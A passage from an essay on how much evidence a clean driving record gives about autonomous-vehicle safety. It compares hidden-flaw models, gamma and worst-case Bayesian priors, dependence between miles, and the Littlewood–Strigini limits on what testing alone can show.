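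So Quiggin is right if the distances are equal and failures arrive independently at a steady rate. Al's point was that they might not.

### Adding a hidden flaw

The AV may have a flaw that makes it worse than human drivers but hasn't yet caused a failure. Quiggin defined $p$ and $q$ for surroundings like San Francisco's, so a fault that appears only in snow doesn't count. To make the AV worse than human drivers, the flaw would have to cause more than 22 failures, on average, over the distance already driven. If those failures came one at a time, the chance of seeing none would be less than $e^{-22}$, and the clean record would rule the flaw out.

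A flaw that bad can stay hidden only if its failures come in rare, large batches. Suppose its trigger occurs on average once in ten test programmes of this length and causes 300 failures each time. The average is then 30 failures per programme, which is worse than the human 22, but any one programme has a 90 per cent chance of missing the trigger. If $f$ is the prior probability that the flaw exists, the posterior probability is

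$$\frac{0.905f}{0.905f+(1-f)}.$$

(The AV's ordinary failures cancel out, because we assume that they are equally likely with or without the flaw.)

| Probability of the flaw before the record | After the clean record |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |

The record provides little evidence about this flaw. Someone who gave the flaw a 5 per cent chance can now be about 95.5 per cent confident that the AV is better than human drivers. That is high confidence, as Quiggin said, but much lower than odds of 8.4 million to 1, and nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the prior probability of the flaw. Someone who gave the flaw a 50 per cent chance can be only 52.5 per cent confident that the AV is better, so Quiggin was wrong to say that the conclusion holds under any model.

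However, the example only works if the flaw is extreme. A small test fleet would run out of cars, or its owner would stop it, long before 300 crashes. Quiggin's reply is therefore fairly convincing for a repeat of GM's tests, but less so for a large fleet running the same software on the same streets, where one trigger could affect many more cars.

### Why the prior matters most when nothing has failed

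The choice of prior can matter even without a hidden flaw. The gamma distribution is a convenient prior for a crash rate, because it works as if we had already seen $a$ crashes in $b$ miles. After $x$ real crashes in $M$ real miles, the average of the posterior is

$$\frac{a+x}{b+M}.$$

Whether we imagine one extra crash or a tenth of one hardly matters when there have been 183 real crashes, but when there have been none, the imagined crashes are the only ones in the calculation. The table assumes $b$ is negligible and gives the number that the true expected crash count has a 95 per cent chance of being below.

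| Imaginary crashes, $a$ | Upper limit after no real crashes | Upper limit after 183 real crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (every rate equally likely) | 3.0 | 206.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 206.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 205.9 |

The choice of prior changes the limit by a factor of five when there are no crashes, and by half a per cent when there are 183. People with very different priors of this kind will end up agreeing about Waymo's injury crashes, but may not agree about deaths.

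*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes an attempt to get a neutral prior, one that lets the data decide, by making $a$ and $b$ as small as possible. This works well when there are plenty of failures. With none, the posterior becomes proportional to 1 divided by the rate and its total probability is infinite, so the method fails in the case where people would most like to use it.

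The 2009 commenter calculated how far AVs would have to drive without a fatal crash, but had a favourable prior and was ready to trust them sooner. The person who replied that AI has weird failure modes had a prior closer to the opposite. Neither disputed the arithmetic, and a clean record of a few million miles couldn't have settled their disagreement.

### Taking the worst prior that fits

Few people could say how likely they think every possible crash rate is, but they might be able to defend one or two statements, such as "I am 90 per cent sure that this car meets its safety target." Conservative Bayesian inference takes only those statements as prior knowledge. Of all the priors consistent with them, it uses the one that gives the least confidence in the safety claim after the test.

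Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to AVs. In their main example, an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the car meets an engineering goal of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, a hundredth of the human rate in the RAND study. The assessor is also certain that the rate is at least one death per $10^{15}$ miles, because a tyre or an engine could fail even if the software were perfect.

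They prove that the worst prior puts all its probability on just two rates, one that meets the goal and one too high for the claim to be true. When there have been no deaths, the good rate is exactly at the goal and the bad one is just above the claimed bound. These two rates are the hardest to tell apart using a clean record, because a much more dangerous car would probably have killed someone already and a much safer one would be more likely to have a clean record. The worst prior gives no probability to the rates in between, because they would count in favour of the claim.

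If $\theta$ is the prior confidence that the car meets the goal $\epsilon$, and $r$ is the claimed upper bound, then after $M$ miles without a death the assessor's confidence in the claim is at least

$$\frac{\theta e^{-\epsilon M}}{\theta e^{-\epsilon M}+(1-\theta)e^{-rM}}.$$

The table shows how many miles it takes to reach 95 per cent confidence that the car is no more deadly than human drivers. The figures for 10 and 90 per cent come from the study, and the figure for 50 per cent comes from the formula.

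| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than humans | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| RAND's method, which uses no prior | 275 million |

A favourable prior cuts RAND's distance by three-quarters, and an unfavourable one increases it by almost as much. Someone who thinks the goal is as likely as not to have been met needs almost exactly RAND's distance, while someone who is already 95 per cent confident that it has been met needs no miles. Most of the confidence in the 69-million-mile result therefore comes from the 90 per cent prior, so the result is only as good as the evidence for that prior.

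The method cannot justify a bound below the goal, however many clean miles the cars drive, because the assessor has not said how likely rates that low are. It also needs more miles than RAND's method if the bound is less than about a third above the goal, even with 90 per cent prior confidence.

Zhao and colleagues also used the method to apply an existing record to a new city or software version. Suppose an AV has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, and the assessor is 99 per cent sure that its death rate in a second city is no higher. The AV then needs about 19 million clean miles in the second city to justify the same claim there. If the assessor is only 80 per cent sure, the AV needs about 170 million. That is more than it needed in the first city, because the assessor was 90 per cent sure that the AV met its goal there but has no such belief about the second city.

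### What one death does

A single death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion, by the formula for one failure. RAND's distance rises only from 275 million to 435 million miles, by the exact Poisson method.

The floor causes most of this increase. After a death, the worst prior moves the good car's death rate from the goal down to the floor, one death per $10^{15}$ miles. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so the death looks like strong evidence that the car is the bad one. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so the floor amounts to one death in more than 300 years of American driving. That seems far too low for a rate that is supposed to include deaths from burst tyres. With a floor 1,000 times higher, the distance falls from 1.56 billion miles to 0.92 billion.

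With many deaths, the method becomes a poor guide to what is likely. In another of the study's examples, a fleet with 43 deaths has to show that it is at least 20 per cent safer than human drivers. The method requires 78.9 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion if every rate is equally likely beforehand. Forty-three deaths in 78.9 billion miles is a twentieth of the human death rate, and few people would doubt that such a fleet was at least 20 per cent safer. Doubt remains under the worst prior because it gives no probability to rates near a twentieth of the human one.

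Waymo's record gives equally strange results. If we count both fatal crashes in its 271 million miles, an assessor who holds the study's two beliefs is guaranteed a confidence of only about 1 in 700 billion that Waymo is as safe as human drivers. If we count only fatal crashes that a Waymo caused, of which there appear to have been none, prior confidence of just over 50 per cent is enough to reach 95 per cent. (As before, RAND's benchmark makes this second comparison too generous to Waymo.) The first result shows that the two beliefs are too limited to support a conclusion once there have been deaths, not that Waymo is dangerous. The assessor would have to justify a more detailed prior.

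A prior that is pessimistic for one question can be optimistic for another, so an assessor can't use the same pessimistic prior for every question. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for confidence in a bound isn't the worst for the average death rate, and that using either in place of the other can make a car look safer than the evidence justifies.

### When one mile depends on the last

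The calculations so far treat miles as independent once the rate is fixed. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets the assessor be unsure about independence as well as the rate. It uses Klotz's 1973 model, in which a failure on one trial may make failure on the next more or less likely.

As before, $x$ is the overall chance of a failure on any mile and $\lambda$ is the chance that a failure leads to another on the next. To keep the overall rate at $x$, the chance of a failure after a clean mile has to be $(1-\lambda)x/(1-x)$. The chance of $n$ clean miles in a row is then

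$$(1-x)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

If $\lambda=x$, the miles are independent. If $\lambda$ is larger, both failures and clean miles tend to come in runs. At $\lambda=1$ every mile has the same outcome as the first, so the chance of a clean record is $1-x$ however long the record is. A car with a one in 10,000 chance of failing on any given mile would then have a 99.99 per cent chance of a clean record over a million miles or a billion.

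Now let $\phi$ be the assessor's prior probability that failures make further failures more likely. The worst prior puts all of $\phi$ on cars that are just too dangerous and have $\lambda=1$. If the assessor is again 90 per cent sure that the car meets its goal, the guaranteed confidence after $M$ clean miles is about

$$\frac{0.9e^{-\epsilon M}}{0.9e^{-\epsilon M}+(0.1-\phi)e^{-rM}+\phi}.$$

The last term doesn't shrink as the miles add up, because more clean miles are no evidence against the possibility that the car's first mile determined the outcome of all the later ones. With the goal and the human death rate from the earlier example, 95 per cent confidence requires the following distances.

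| Doubt about independence, $\phi$ | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 0 | 69 million |
| 1% | 82 million |
| 2% | 100 million |
| 4% | 207 million |
| 5% | No distance is enough |

A doubt of 1 per cent adds less than a fifth to the distance. Above about 4.5 per cent, the assessor can never reach 95 per cent confidence. Salako and Zhao found a similarly abrupt effect in a general software example. After 100,000 clean tests, the 99 per cent upper bound on the failure probability was 4.7 in 100,000 if the tests were independent, but 1 in 10 with a doubt of only 0.35 per cent.

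A very long clean record can lower the guaranteed confidence. With a doubt of 1 per cent, that confidence rises to 98.8 per cent at about 620 million miles and then declines, falling back below 95 per cent after about 14 billion. A car that only just met its goal would kill someone every 9 billion miles on average, so a clean record longer than that starts to look suspicious. Salako and Zhao mention that in software testing, such a record can arise because the tests are too easy or because faulty checking misses failures.

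Salako and Muhammad found the same rise and fall when they applied a related model to a safety monitor inside an AV. The more confident the assessor was in the monitor and in the independence of the trials, the longer the results stayed close to those for independent trials.

The opposite doubt, that a failure might make further failures less likely, makes almost no difference. Failures and successes might then alternate, for example if a tester mixed hard cases with easy ones, but a long record with no failures is evidence against that pattern.

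A few isolated failures can eventually help an assessor become confident in the car's safety. If the outcome of the first mile determined the outcome of every other mile, the car would fail on every mile or on none, so one failure among many clean miles rules that out. Salako and Zhao show that confidence can then approach certainty as clean miles accumulate, provided the assessor's initial doubt that miles are independent was small enough. But each failure also greatly increases the number of miles needed.

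The extreme case, in which an AV's first mile decides whether it will kill someone on every later mile, is unrealistic. Waymo's ordinary injury crashes have happened separately over several years, which rules out anything close to that case for such crashes. The extreme case is more relevant to a fleet that keeps driving the same easy streets, because its millionth mile there may test little that its first thousand didn't. An assessor who can show that the miles covered varied streets and weather has good grounds for making $\phi$ small, and then assuming independence does little harm.

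### The limit of testing alone

Littlewood and Strigini worked out in 1993 what a clean record can show when the assessor starts out treating every failure rate as equally likely. After a time $t_0$ without a failure, the chance of getting through a further time $t$ without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

So the system has an even chance of running as long again without failing. Tesla's taxis had driven 3.1 million driverless miles by mid-October 2026, without an injury according to the company. If that is correct, this formula gives them a 50 per cent chance of another 3.1 million miles without an injury crash, but only a 9 per cent chance of another 31 million.

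Even with a favourable prior, a short test without failures will convince someone that a system is highly reliable only if they were nearly convinced before it. In an example from the same paper, a system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without a failure, and it is tested for 1,000 hours. Under one prior that lets the system meet this requirement, a clean test raises its chance of lasting a million hours from 46 to 50 per cent.

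The paper was mainly about requirements such as the aircraft regulators' limit of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for critical systems. At 25 mph, RAND's human death rate is about 270 deaths per billion hours, so showing that an AV is as safe as a human driver is much easier, and a large fleet can do it by driving. The engineering goal in the example from Zhao and colleagues is 2.7 deaths per billion hours, much closer to the aircraft standard. Showing that an AV meets this goal by driving alone would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death, or roughly 135 years at Waymo's early-2026 pace.

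Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, write that the limit on what anyone can show about software depends on the system and the evidence available. They were correcting a common reading of the 1993 paper, that it had set a fixed numerical limit, but they still thought some requirements were beyond what could be shown. In such cases, they wrote, society can do without the system, use it with limited confidence, or accept a less strict requirement at first. They wanted people to treat this as a decision about acceptable risk, without overstating the technical evidence.

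### What could justify a prior

A developer's track record is the most obvious source of prior confidence. If a company's method has succeeded in all $n$ of its earlier projects, and we started with no idea how often it works, the chance that it succeeds next time is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

To justify 90 per cent confidence this way, a company would need eight earlier AV programs, all shown to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and no company has even one. Littlewood and Strigini add that the earlier programs have to be similar to the new one, and that nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

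The design of the car may be a better source of prior knowledge. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on a separate safety system that checks the main software and can stop the car. Such a system can be much simpler than the main software and may not need machine learning, so engineers can verify it by established methods. But how well it works depends on which mistakes the main software makes, and those change with each update. Stopping can also be dangerous, as it was on US 101 in October 2025.

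Mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but not that the specification covers everything that happens in the street. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false, which an assessor would need to know to turn a proof into a probability. They also argued that computers can now run enormous numbers of simulated tests so easily that the main doubt is whether the simulator and the software that marks the results are right, rather than whether there are enough tests.

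Gradual change can also support a prior. If each new version differs only slightly from a trusted one and stays in service long enough to build up a record, some of the confidence in the old version carries over. This requires engineers to understand how the parts of the system affect each other, which can be hard, as the school-bus fault that Waymo traced to its August 2025 release shows.

Evidence about human drivers doesn't help with any of this. Jim Harrison, a commenter on Quiggin's post, said he got his priors from a history of the twentieth century that recorded the number of car deaths in every year. That is a good reason to think $q$ is high, but it is no evidence about $p$.

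Experts still have to turn the evidence into a number. Salako and Muhammad recommend using formal methods to question them, such as asking how surprised they would be to see particular failures. Assessors of nuclear power plants have used such methods where data were scarce. The methods are meant to open the experts' judgement to scrutiny, since there may be no single correct answer. If the experts can defend both 50 and 90 per cent for the car in the example, the assessor should report both distances, 273 million and 69 million miles respectively.
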